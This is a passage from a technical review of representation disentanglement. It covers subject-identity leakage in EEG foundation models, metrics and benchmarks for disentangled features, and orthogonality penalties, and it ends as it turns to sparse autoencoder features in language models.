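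Without adversarial training, a classifier could predict race with 64.5% accuracy, so the training did remove some of the information. In another test, it reduced a new classifier's accuracy at predicting gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%, although the adversarial classifier's accuracy was again close to 50%. Making the adversarial classifiers larger, giving them more weight in training and using several at once all helped, but none of these changes removed all the information.

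A new probe is also a more independent test than the value of an orthogonality or covariance penalty, which training has already pushed down.

### How much of the variation comes from the person

A foundation model is a large network that researchers train on many unlabeled recordings and then reuse for different tasks. Lin and colleagues studied three EEG foundation models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, all trained to fill in hidden stretches of recordings. The training data ranged from about 2,500 hours for LaBraM to 60,000 for REVE. This training includes no objective for separating task information from subject information.

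The researchers chose four datasets that differ in the kind of label and in whether earlier research had established an EEG marker that holds across people.

| Dataset | People | Label | Kind of label | Established marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT | 36 | Rest or mental arithmetic | Paired | Yes |
| SleepDep | 36 | Rested or awake for 24 hours | Paired | No |
| ADFTD | 65 | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | Trait | Yes |
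| Stress | 17 | Self-reported stress | Trait | No |

(Three people in the Stress dataset changed labels between recordings, so the researchers left them out when they needed a fixed label.)

Each model converted five-second windows into vectors of 200 or 512 numbers. The share of variance due to the person is

subject share = Σ nₚ ‖average for person p − overall average‖² / Σ ‖feature vector − overall average‖²

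where nₚ is the number of windows from person p. The sum on top runs over people, and the sum below runs over windows. The label share uses the averages for each label instead. For the task vectors in the earlier batch of four trials from Anna and Ben, the subject share is 36% and the label share is 64%.

In the foundation models, the subject share ranged from 18% to 59% and the label share from 0.5% to 6.6%. Part of this gap arises because a dataset with more people than labels gives a larger subject share even for random vectors. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the models' subject share with that of random vectors, whose share is about (people − 1)/(windows − 1). The models' subject share was 13 to 89 times as large in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

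These multiples are hard to compare across datasets. LaBraM's subject share was 27% on EEGMAT and 21% on Stress, but this was 13 times the random baseline on EEGMAT and 71 times on Stress, because Stress has more windows and fewer people. Any feature that stays steady during a recording will exceed the baseline, even if it reflects only the electrode positions that day. ADFTD has only one recording per person, so the effects of the person and the recording can't be separated.

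The researchers then trained the models further on the labels (fine-tuning). The subject share rose in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 percentage points. CBraMod's share on Stress, for example, rose from 18.5% to 81.2%. The label share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points on the two datasets with established markers but hardly changed on the others. So training on the label can make features more specific to the person, even when the label is paired and identity doesn't help predict it.

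The size of the increase is less certain. In a related test, Lin and colleagues pooled features from five fine-tuned copies of each model, with each copy applied to different people. If they did the same here, differences between the copies would count as differences between people.

### Erasing identity

A large subject share doesn't necessarily harm decoding, because a classifier can ignore it. Lin and colleagues tested this by using LEACE to erase the person's identity from the features before fine-tuning. For 36 people, this removes 35 directions from the feature space.

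The table shows how accurately probes identified the person, in percent, and how much the accuracy of a linear task classifier changed, in percentage points. Both use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Chance accuracy for identifying the person is 2.8% on EEGMAT and SleepDep, 1.5% on ADFTD and 6% to 7% on Stress.

| Dataset | Model | Linear, before | Linear, after | Nonlinear, after | Change in task accuracy |
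|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT | LaBraM | 79.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | +12.0 |
| EEGMAT | CBraMod | 70.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | +6.0 |
| EEGMAT | REVE | 99.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | +7.4 |
| SleepDep | LaBraM | 73.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | +1.9 |
| SleepDep | CBraMod | 73.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 | +0.9 |
| SleepDep | REVE | 97.3 | 1.1 | 56.4 | +7.4 |
| ADFTD | LaBraM | 93.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | – |
| ADFTD | CBraMod | 90.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | – |
| ADFTD | REVE | 99.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 | – |
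| Stress | LaBraM | 64.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Stress | CBraMod | 59.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | – |
| Stress | REVE | 98.0 | 5.3 | 40.0 | – |

The linear probes fell to chance or below, as the LEACE theorem predicts. But an accuracy of 0.0% is suspicious, because guessing would give 2.8%. The researchers probably included the test windows when they computed the erasure. Suppose the erasure sets Anna's average to zero over five equal blocks of windows. If the four training blocks average 0.1, the test block must average −0.4, so a linear probe learns to associate Anna with positive values even though her test values are negative on average. If this happened, the zeros confirm the theorem for those windows but don't show that identity would stay hidden in later recordings.

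The nonlinear probe, a network with one hidden layer, could still identify people from REVE's features on three datasets, with 56.4% accuracy on SleepDep. Its accuracy was close to chance for LaBraM and CBraMod, though somewhat above chance on SleepDep (4.3% and 5.5%). REVE differs from the other two models in its training data, loss and architecture, so we can't tell from this study why its features kept more subject information.

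Erasing identity improved task decoding on EEGMAT by 6 to 12 points, or roughly 4 to 9 of the 72 recordings. Before the erasure, all three models did worse than a simple classifier with hand-designed features, which scored 84.7%. Afterwards, LaBraM reached 87.5%. The SleepDep results are not very informative because the models started at only 54% to 56%, and guessing gives 50%.

The same procedure improved accuracy for all three models on three further datasets with established markers. Gains ranged from 4 to 27 points, and from 8 to 27 points on one of the three, a motor imagery dataset. On two datasets without established markers, accuracy fell in five of six cases, by as much as 18 points. LEACE can lower accuracy because it deletes whole directions, along with any task information they contain.

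These gains are better evidence than PTSM's ablations that separation helps, because we know what the researchers removed. But the number of erased directions suggests that Lin and colleagues used the test people's averages too, so a new user might have to supply some recordings to get the same benefit. They also don't report a control that erases 35 random directions. With only 72 recordings, having fewer features might reduce overfitting whatever those features contain.

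### Labels that can't be tested this way

The last column is empty for ADFTD and Stress because their labels are traits. As shown earlier, erasing identity also prevents a linear classifier from predicting any trait. Accuracy would therefore drop whether the model had found a real sign of Alzheimer's disease or had only recognized people.

Testing in the other direction is no better. Anything that identifies the person also determines the diagnosis, so a probe that reads the diagnosis from the subject vector does not reveal leakage.

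We can still test whether a task vector distinguishes individual patients, since that information goes beyond the diagnosis. But a vector that encoded only age, or another trait correlated with the diagnosis, could also pass this test.

For a condition that comes and goes, Lin and colleagues recommend recording the same people with and without it, so that the label varies within each person instead of being a fixed trait. For a permanent condition such as dementia, they recommend checking the features against independent physiological evidence.

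### A physical source of identity

Probes can also help to find out which property of the signal identifies people. EEG power generally falls as frequency rises, and rhythms such as alpha appear as peaks above this sloping background. Lin and colleagues fitted the formula

log₁₀ power = b − χ log₁₀ f + peaks

to each electrode, where f is frequency, b sets the overall level and χ sets the steepness. The part without peaks is the aperiodic background, also called the 1/f background. Earlier studies had found that it stays fairly stable within a person and can distinguish people, and it may reflect the balance of excitation and inhibition in the cortex.

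The researchers divided the signal's amplitude at each frequency by the fitted background, rebuilt the recording and passed it through the frozen models. For LaBraM and CBraMod, the accuracy of a linear identity probe dropped by 9 to 19 points on all four datasets. Removing the peaks instead of the background changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

The background is only one source of identity information. After the background was removed, LaBraM's probe still identified the subject correctly in 69% of EEGMAT windows, down from 88%. The accuracy of REVE's probe changed by no more than 1.2 points, so REVE's features must contain enough identity information from other sources to identify subjects about as well without the background.

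Recordings without their usual background are unfamiliar to the models, so removing it might damage all of their features. Removing the peaks only partly controls for this, because it alters the signal less. The task probes are a better check. On EEGMAT, removing the background lowered CBraMod's identity accuracy by 18.9 points but its task accuracy by only 1.0. LaBraM's task accuracy fell by 8.3 points on the same dataset, so general damage is harder to rule out for that model.

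This result aids interpretation because it links identity in two of the models to a property that any EEG researcher can measure in the original recording. It came from fitting a known model of the spectrum and editing the input, not from a training penalty. A subject branch trained with PTSM's penalties would still need this kind of analysis before anyone could say what it encodes.

### A content branch that still identifies people

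Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, probed a network trained to separate task from subject. DEFT is an adapter that splits a foundation model's output into a "content" branch for the task and a "style" branch for the subject. It doesn't use orthogonality, covariance or sparsity penalties. One of its losses instead concerns change over time:

ordering loss = max(0, m + Var(style) − Var(content))

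Var measures how much a branch varies between the time windows of one trial, so this loss pushes content to vary more than style by at least the margin m. Another loss keeps style steady within a trial, and a contrastive loss pushes trials from the same person toward similar style vectors. A reconstruction loss requires the two branches together to recover the original features. The adapter also subtracts part of each branch's current estimate from the other branch's input. Only the content branch feeds the task classifier, but no loss directly penalizes identity information in that branch.

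DEFT improved balanced accuracy on new people by an average of 0.046 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.075) over 24 comparisons across six datasets and four foundation models. The added parameters alone don't explain the gain. On the motor imagery dataset, CBraMod scored 0.558 with DEFT, 0.481 with an ordinary adapter of matching size, and 0.475 with adversarial training against identity.

The ablations, all on CBraMod, had different effects across datasets. On the emotion and sleep-staging datasets, removing any one component changed accuracy by less than 0.01. On motor imagery, each removal lowered accuracy by 0.09 to 0.18, to below the 0.487 that CBraMod reached without DEFT in one training run. Removing one component therefore reduced accuracy more than removing all of DEFT, which suggests that the components depend on each other and that the drops don't measure their separate contributions.

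On a dataset of imagined speech, Deng and colleagues report that the full network averaged 0.689 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.017, but they also list a single run that scored 0.512. That run can't be one of the three, so the two setups must differ. The ablated networks scored between 0.478 and 0.497, about 0.2 below the three-run average but only 0.02 to 0.03 below the single run. Their scores match the single run's setup, so the smaller difference is the better estimate of the ablations' effect.

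The researchers froze the trained network and fitted linear probes to see what each branch contained. They tested the task probes on new people and the identity probes on unseen trials from known people. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | Task from content | Task from style | Person from content | Person from style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, emotion (FACED) | 26.2 | 24.6 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
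| CodeBrain, emotion (FACED) | 26.8 | 26.0 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| CBraMod, motor imagery | 34.1 | 31.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| CBraMod, mental arithmetic | 67.1 | 65.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| CBraMod, imagined speech | 39.6 | 38.5 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| CBraMod, depression | 97.6 | 93.0 | 6.3 | 20.0 |

In every row, the task is easier to read from the content branch and the person is easier to read from the style branch. Deng and colleagues take this as a measure of how the branches specialize, but the differences are tiny except on the depression dataset. On FACED, a linear probe could identify the person from CBraMod's content branch 92% of the time, where guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The content branch still carries a lot of information about identity, barely less than the style branch in five of the six rows, and nonlinear probes might find more.

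Identity may even have become easier to read. A linear probe on CBraMod's original features identified FACED subjects with 64% accuracy, compared with 92% for the content branch. For CodeBrain, the figures were 76% and 97%. The probes may not have used identical procedures, and ordinary fine-tuning might have had the same effect, so we can't attribute the increase to DEFT. But the results don't support the idea that DEFT works by giving the classifier features without identity information.

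The probes also didn't test everything the classifier receives. DEFT computes content and style from an average over groups of channels, then adds each group's difference from that average to both branches. The researchers averaged over the groups again before probing, which cancels these differences exactly. A task classifier that doesn't average this way can still use the differences, which DEFT never separated into content and style.

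The depression dataset is the exception. Identity accuracy was 37% for the features before the split and 6.3% for content. Because the label is a trait of the person, a probe could reach about 3% accuracy on the dataset's 62 people from a vector that encoded only the diagnosis, by guessing the same patient for every patient and the same control for every control. The content branch is fairly close to that baseline, so it may have discarded most differences within each group, but this doesn't show which shared trait it encodes.

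### A later session and a direct attack on identity

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, used a stricter train-test split. The SEED-IV dataset has three sessions from each of 15 people. Bindra trained a network to recognize four emotions in the first two sessions, without trying to separate task from subject, and tested identity probes on the third. A simple edit then removed 12 directions that distinguished the people. The table shows identity accuracy in percent, where chance is 6.7%.

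| Probe | Original features | After removing 12 directions | Shuffled identity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.1 | 29.8 | 6.6 |
| Nearest neighbors | 35.0 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 36.6 | 34.0 | 6.7 |
| Small neural network | 43.5 | 32.4 | 6.7 |

Identity therefore survives from one session to another, and the shuffled labels rule out a simple fault in the probes. The table also shows why a test needs several kinds of probe. The linear probe was the most accurate before the edit but lost 18 points after it, so on its own it would make the edit look effective. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than 3 points and was the most accurate afterwards. These are averages over only three runs, and the linear probe's results varied a lot. The nonlinear probes also had less training data, so they may understate the leakage.

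*NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) shows the clearest reduction in identity information on a paired task. The method starts with 17 hand-designed features from the EEGMAT dataset, such as the power in different frequency bands, and the products of every pair. An encoder learned to distinguish rest from arithmetic while adversarial classifiers tried to predict gender, age group and identity.

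After training, the researchers discarded the adversarial classifiers and trained three new kinds of classifier on the encoder's output. The table gives the highest balanced accuracy any of them reached, in percent.

| What the classifier predicts | Original features | NeuroPriv | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic | 78.8 | 78.1 | 50.0 |
| Person | 69.2 | 20.6 | 2.8 |
| Gender | 85.8 | 56.3 | 50.0 |
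| Age group | 78.9 | 46.7 | 33.3 |

The encoder removed most of the readable identity information with almost no loss in task performance. DEFT did not achieve this on any paired dataset. The best of the new classifiers still identified the person about seven times as often as chance.

Gomasta and colleagues tested only one dataset and didn't hold out a separate session. The identity test requires the same people in the training and test data, and the task result seems to come from the same split, so 78.1% is probably the task accuracy for people who also appear in the training data. With a different split, the original features gave 60.8% accuracy for the task and 32.2% for age group, which is about chance. The high age accuracy in the table may therefore come from recognizing people whose ages were in the training data.

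## Experiments in which the true factors are known

Every EEG recording in a motor imagery study is labeled with the person and which hand they imagined moving, so a researcher can probe a task vector for either one. But nobody records how thick the skull was, how firmly the person imagined gripping or how far the cap had slipped, so researchers can't check whether any of the vector's 64 entries represents one of these factors. They can do this check with artificial data such as Shapes3D, a standard dataset in which a program draws each picture from chosen values of an object's color, size, viewing angle and a few other factors. Researchers can compare every feature a network learns with every factor, and decide in advance whether the factors vary independently.

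### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the correlation between a feature and a factor, but it misses curved relations. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes a more general set of scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. A predictor, often built from decision trees, learns to work out each factor from the features. The scores depend on how accurate it is and how much it relies on each feature:

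- Disentanglement is high when each feature helps to predict only one factor.
- Completeness is high when a single feature is enough to predict each factor.
- Informativeness is high when the predictions are accurate.

For one feature, let p₁ to p_K be the shares of its importance that go to each of the K factors. Its disentanglement is

1 + Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 if the feature helps with only one factor and 0 if it helps with all of them equally. Completeness uses the same formula for each factor, with the shares taken across features and the number of features as the base of the logarithm. Overall disentanglement is an average over features, weighted by their importance, so constant features don't count. Overall completeness is an unweighted average over factors.

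Suppose the factors are the hand h and the grip e from the earlier example, each equal to 1 or −1, and the network has three features. The table assumes that the predictor relies equally on equally useful features.

| Network | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | h | e | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated | h | h | e | 1 | 0.68 |
| Packed | 2h + e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
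| Rotated | (h + e)/√2 | (h − e)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

A flexible predictor can recover both factors perfectly from each of the four networks, so they tie on informativeness. With a linear predictor, the packed network would score lower, because its one feature has a correlation of 0.89 with the hand but only 0.45 with the grip. *DCI-ES* (2022) notes that, in general, informativeness is measured accurately only if the predictor has enough capacity to extract everything the features contain.

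The disentanglement score can also be low for a feature that mostly reflects one factor. A feature with 75% of its importance on the hand and 25% on the grip scores only 0.19. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the formula for a similar reason, giving an example that scores only 0.6 even though each feature reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly.

The rotated network scores 0 even though the hand and the grip lie along perpendicular directions and a linear probe can recover both. The score measures whether single features have a clear meaning, which is a stricter requirement than whether a probe can separate the factors.

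### Digits and faces

XCov, a covariance penalty similar to PTSM's, dates from 2014, before these scores existed, and Cheung and colleagues judged separation by looking at pictures. One of their autoencoders split its code for handwritten digits into ten class predictions and two further numbers, z. They could change a digit's slant and size by changing z with the class fixed, and the style stayed the same when they changed only the class. The network classified 98.35% of test digits correctly. A stronger design with the penalty reached 99.01%, and a similar network without it, from earlier work, reached 99.06%, so the penalty reduced accuracy little or not at all.

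The faces were a harder test. The researchers had about 102,000 small grayscale pictures, of which 4,178 were labeled with one of seven expressions, and z had 793 entries. They encoded the face of someone who wasn't in the training data, replaced the expression with another and decoded the result. With XCov, the decoded picture showed the new expression on what looked like the same person. Without XCov, changing the expression had no effect, because the decoder could get the original expression from z.

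This experiment tests separate control and compares networks with and without the penalty, so it is more informative than many later ablations. However, the researchers judged the results only by looking at the pictures. They didn't train a probe to detect the expression in z or use the database's identity labels, so we don't know how much leakage remained. A proof in *scCBGM* for the same kind of penalty covers only first-order covariance, so it doesn't establish how much remained either.

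The penalty was also unnecessary when z was small. With two entries for digits, or fewer than ten for faces, z didn't encode the class even without the penalty, presumably because it had no room for information that the decoder already received from the class predictions. But such a small z made training on faces much harder. PTSM's subject vector has 64 entries, so its size alone probably wouldn't keep task information out.

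### Twelve thousand networks

By 2018 researchers had proposed many penalties for learning separate factors without labels. Locatello and colleagues, who proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, also tested how well such methods work in practice. They trained six methods at six penalty strengths on seven artificial or carefully controlled image datasets, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. This produced 12,600 networks.

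All six methods were variational autoencoders. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each of ten features, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from samples drawn around those means. A penalty pushes the features toward independence, and its form differs between methods. In DIP-VAE-I, it directly pushes the covariances between the means toward zero.

As the penalties got stronger, the sampled features generally became less dependent on one another. But the means, which researchers usually use as the features, became more dependent, except in DIP-VAE-I. DIP-VAE-I still didn't have consistently better disentanglement scores than the other methods. The earlier example of rotated features would lead us to expect this result.

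On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky seed was often enough for a network with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting. Researchers could get an impressive result from almost any method by training many networks and reporting only the best.

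Finding the best-disentangled network without labels would also be hard, because measures such as reconstruction error didn't reliably identify the well-disentangled ones. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and penalty strength from results they already had. When the dataset and score matched those of the earlier results, this choice did at least as well as a random one 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% when the dataset differed, and to 54.9% when both differed.

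The researchers also found no consistent relationship between disentanglement scores and how well a classifier learned from few examples, which they measured by comparing its accuracy after 100 labeled examples with its accuracy after 10,000. They didn't test whether people found the features easier to understand, but they named interpretability as a promising benefit to investigate. Their longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores sometimes give conflicting results about which networks are disentangled.

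The seed could matter just as much for the individual entries of PTSM's task vector, which the labels don't distinguish. Training the same network with several seeds would show whether the same features appear each time.

### Factors that go together

The factors in these datasets are independent by design, but factors in real data can be correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet, and older people differ from younger ones in several brain rhythms at once. Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 networks to study the effect of correlation between two factors (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2020).

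They first proved that correlation between factors works against the usual methods for separating them. A variational autoencoder assumes that its features are independent. If one feature encodes height and another encodes foot length, the model will generate tall people with tiny feet more often than they occur in the data. It can match the data perfectly only by mixing the two factors within its features.

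The researchers then sampled images so that the values of two factors lay close to a straight line, with a spread of σ around it. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the learned features, where a higher score means more entanglement. The table gives the score for the correlated pair, followed in brackets by the median for the other pairs.

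| Dataset and correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The correlated pair is substantially more entangled on Shapes3D, but the effect is small on the other two datasets. Träuble and colleagues call it substantial on all three.

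Of 180 networks trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D pictures, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed size and angle. One of its features tracked the line along which size and angle rise together, and another tracked departures from that line, so neither represented size or angle alone. This didn't show in the overall score because the network separated the other factors well. Despite this entanglement, the network could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training.

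A few labels were enough to remove much of the entanglement. The researchers took 100 pictures with known sizes and angles, fitted a linear regression from the two entangled features to the two factors, and replaced the features with the predictions. At σ = 0.2 the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly more, to 0.15. This method can fail when a factor, such as color, has no natural order, or when the correlation is spread over more than two features.

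Training on pairs of pictures that differed in only one factor, without identifying that factor, worked even better. The networks often reached perfect disentanglement at every strength of correlation. The nearest equivalent in EEG would be two consecutive trials from one person, one for each hand, with the cap in the same place. The match would only be approximate, because attention and background rhythms also drift between trials.

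Later work has made it easier to test methods on correlated factors. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) came with public code for many correlated settings. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tests a method that doesn't require independent features. On Shapes3D, the method's disentanglement score was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. This result is encouraging, but the score is an average over all factors, and the same kind of score hid the entangled pair in the earlier study.

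*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found in simulations that several standard disentanglement scores never reached their maximum when the factors were strongly dependent, however well the features separated them. A lower score on correlated data may therefore reflect a limitation of the score as well as poorer separation by the network.

### Making concept directions orthogonal

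Real photographs with enough labels can also serve as a test. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has labels for 40 attributes, such as beards, neckties and blond hair. Many of these attributes are correlated. For example, most of the people with beards or neckties are men.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with networks that had already been through training. For each attribute they computed a concept direction, which points from the activations for pictures without the attribute toward those for pictures with it. Attributes that often occur together had similar directions. The researchers then adjusted all the directions at once by minimizing

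fit loss + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept direction. The fit loss keeps each direction aligned with its concept, and the penalty pushes the directions toward right angles with each other. The penalty has the same form as the orthonormality loss of Yin and colleagues. The directions all share one set of coordinates, unlike PTSM's two branches.

A small calculation shows when this should help. Suppose a network represents "beard" along the direction (1, 0) and "necktie" along (0, 1), each attribute is present in half the pictures, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The method for computing directions gives (1, 0.5) for "beard", because pictures with beards also tend to contain neckties, and (0.5, 1) for "necktie". The cosine between them is 0.8. Turning the two directions apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

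But the network might really represent two concepts along directions 60 degrees apart. If the concepts are uncorrelated in the data, the computed directions are already correct, and making them perpendicular turns each one 15 degrees away from its concept. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases, so we need to test what the directions do.

The researchers built a dataset with factors they controlled. They stamped a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network learning to recognize blond hair would use the stamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a stamp and a tenth of those without. They then removed the stamp's direction from the running network. Removing the original direction improved accuracy slightly on pictures that all had a stamp but reduced it significantly on clean pictures, because the edit also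 removed other information. With the orthogonal direction, the network did well on both.

In another test, adding the original "necktie" direction to a model that generates faces also added mustaches and eyeglasses. Adding the orthogonal direction produced a necktie with less change to the rest of the face. The evidence is a handful of example pictures.

Erogullari and colleagues varied the penalty strength α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ and measured how well each direction ranked pictures with its concept above those without. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the directions became almost perfectly orthogonal and ranked the pictures slightly better than before. At larger values they stayed orthogonal, but the ranking got drastically worse. If the penalty is strong enough, any set of orthogonal directions gives a low loss, including random ones unrelated to the concepts. Even at a moderate strength, the ranking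 got worse for some concepts. It fell most for "young" and improved most for "pale skin".

### Orthogonal subspaces without labels

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for groups of mutually exclusive features without using concept labels. A word can't be both "Alice" and "Bob", so a network can store the two in overlapping directions without confusing them. Features from different groups can occur together, so they need directions that overlap less.

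They tested this idea on a small autoencoder that compressed 40 known features, in two groups of 20, into 12 numbers. At most one feature from each group was active at a time. After ordinary training with no orthogonality penalty, features from different groups were perpendicular, and features within a group overlapped.

Their method finds the groups from the activations alone. It rotates the 12-dimensional space and splits the new coordinates into blocks, choosing the rotation that brings each data point as close as possible to its nearest neighbor within each block. Points have close neighbors when a block contains a single group, because they lie along a few lines, but they spread out over all the combinations when a block mixes two groups. The method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, with six coordinates each.

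Every rotation in this search, right or wrong, produces perpendicular blocks. The distance between neighbors identifies the right rotation, so orthogonality alone wouldn't have found the groups.

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which earlier research had traced how certain information flows. They replaced the activations in one block at a time and measured how far the effect of each piece of information was concentrated in a single block. Their method scored 0.71 on average over five tests, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative, but the alternative did better on the most direct measure in two of the tests.

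### Separation without a penalty

Several networks, including the toy autoencoder, separated factors without an orthogonality penalty. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to decide which side of each of many lines a hidden point was on, given a series of noisy, distorted measurements of the point.

Because of the noise, the best answer to each question is a probability, which is near 50% for a point close to the line and near 0% or 100% for one far away. The probability therefore indicates the point's distance from the line. In a plane, the distances from two lines that aren't parallel are enough to locate the point. Vafidis and colleagues prove that a network giving the best possible answers must encode an estimate of every factor if there are at least as many questions as factors and the questions' boundaries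 point in enough different directions. With the usual output functions, a linear probe can read the estimate, at least approximately. With many more questions than factors and random boundaries, the factors also lie along perpendicular directions.

In the experiments with two factors, linear probes trained on three quarters of the plane explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter, compared with 97% for probes trained on the whole plane. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state with every measurement, needed many questions before the factors became perpendicular. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, needed only about as many questions as factors.

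Individual units still responded to both factors, so a score designed for one factor per feature could miss this kind of separation. The result also depends on having enough questions, and a left-or-right label provides only one.

A network's initial weights can affect how it represents information as much as the questions it is trained to answer. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks to report either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on a cue. Networks with small initial weights represented the two relevant positions along perpendicular directions and shrank the irrelevant position in each context. Networks with large initial weights kept both positions in both contexts, and they learned up to ten times faster but tolerated noise less well.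 Brain scans of people doing a similar task and recordings from one of two monkeys looked more like the networks with small initial weights. Removing an orthogonality penalty in an ablation could therefore give different results depending on the initial weights.

Other networks learn a task well without orthogonalizing. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice as they ran along two virtual tracks. The tracks looked identical except for a cue that indicated whether the reward would be near or far. As the mice learned, the neural activity at places that looked the same but had different meanings became nearly perpendicular.

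The researchers then trained artificial networks to predict what the mouse would see next. Several standard recurrent networks and transformers predicted very accurately, but their activity at the matching places stayed highly correlated unless the training objective encouraged orthogonality. This is possible because the output depends on only some directions in the activity, and two states can differ in those directions while sharing everything else. Recurrent networks with a softmax activation function, which makes units compete, developed orthogonal activity without that encouragement. These results don't conflict with those of Vafidis and colleagues, who measured the angle between the directions for two factors, whereas Sun and colleagues measured the angle between the activity for two situations.

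Orthogonality can still matter for behavior. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which players report the direction of a central bird and ignore the birds around it. People make more mistakes when the surrounding birds point in a different direction. The researchers fitted a separate network to the choices and response times of each of 75 experienced players, and the networks reproduced how much each player's accuracy dropped in those cases.

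From the fourth layer on, networks that represented the central bird and the distractors along more nearly perpendicular directions lost less accuracy to distraction. In networks trained simply to give the right answer, these directions were even more nearly perpendicular, and distractors didn't reduce accuracy at all. The angle didn't predict how much distractors slowed the responses. How well a probe could read the distracting direction from a network didn't predict its loss of accuracy, which counts against the explanation that better players suppress the distracting information.

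For EEG, this suggests that the angle between identity information and the directions the task classifier uses may matter more than how easily a probe can read identity. But Jaffe and colleagues found only a correlation across 75 networks, which may differ in other ways that affect accuracy. Testing whether the angle itself affects accuracy would require changing it inside a trained network and seeing whether the network's mistakes change.

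## Interventions on language-model features

In language-model experiments, researchers train a network with a sparsity penalty and an orthogonality penalty, which changes the angles between features. They then turn one feature up or down while the model is running and observe what else changes. Jing and colleagues did not run this kind of test on PTSM, so these experiments are the closest evidence on whether the penalties allow features to be controlled separately. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, an orthogonality penalty made edits more reliable, but in another, features that looked well separated still affected unrelated concepts.

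### More features than dimensions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token at each layer by a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can store far more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept a direction and adding up the directions of the concepts that are present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image network. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball are roughly the sum of its activations for separate pictures of each.

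A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts the activations x into thousands of feature values z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a dictionary vector and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while an L1 penalty or a top-k rule keeps most features at zero. To steer the model, a researcher changes one z value, rebuilds the activations and runs the remaining layers as usual.

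Unlike PTSM's two branches, the dictionary vectors share one set of coordinates, so the angles between them are meaningful. But the vectors can't all be perpendicular, because the dictionaries in these experiments often have 65,536 vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

An inequality known as the Welch bound limits how close to perpendicular they can get. For d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least

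(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

For three vectors in a plane, this gives 0.25, as in the earlier example. For Gemma's dictionary it gives 0.00042, or a typical cosine of about 0.02. Random vectors average 1/m, or 0.00043, which is within 4% of the best possible value, so an orthogonality penalty is useful mainly for removing overlaps that training creates.

### Why sparsity makes features overlap

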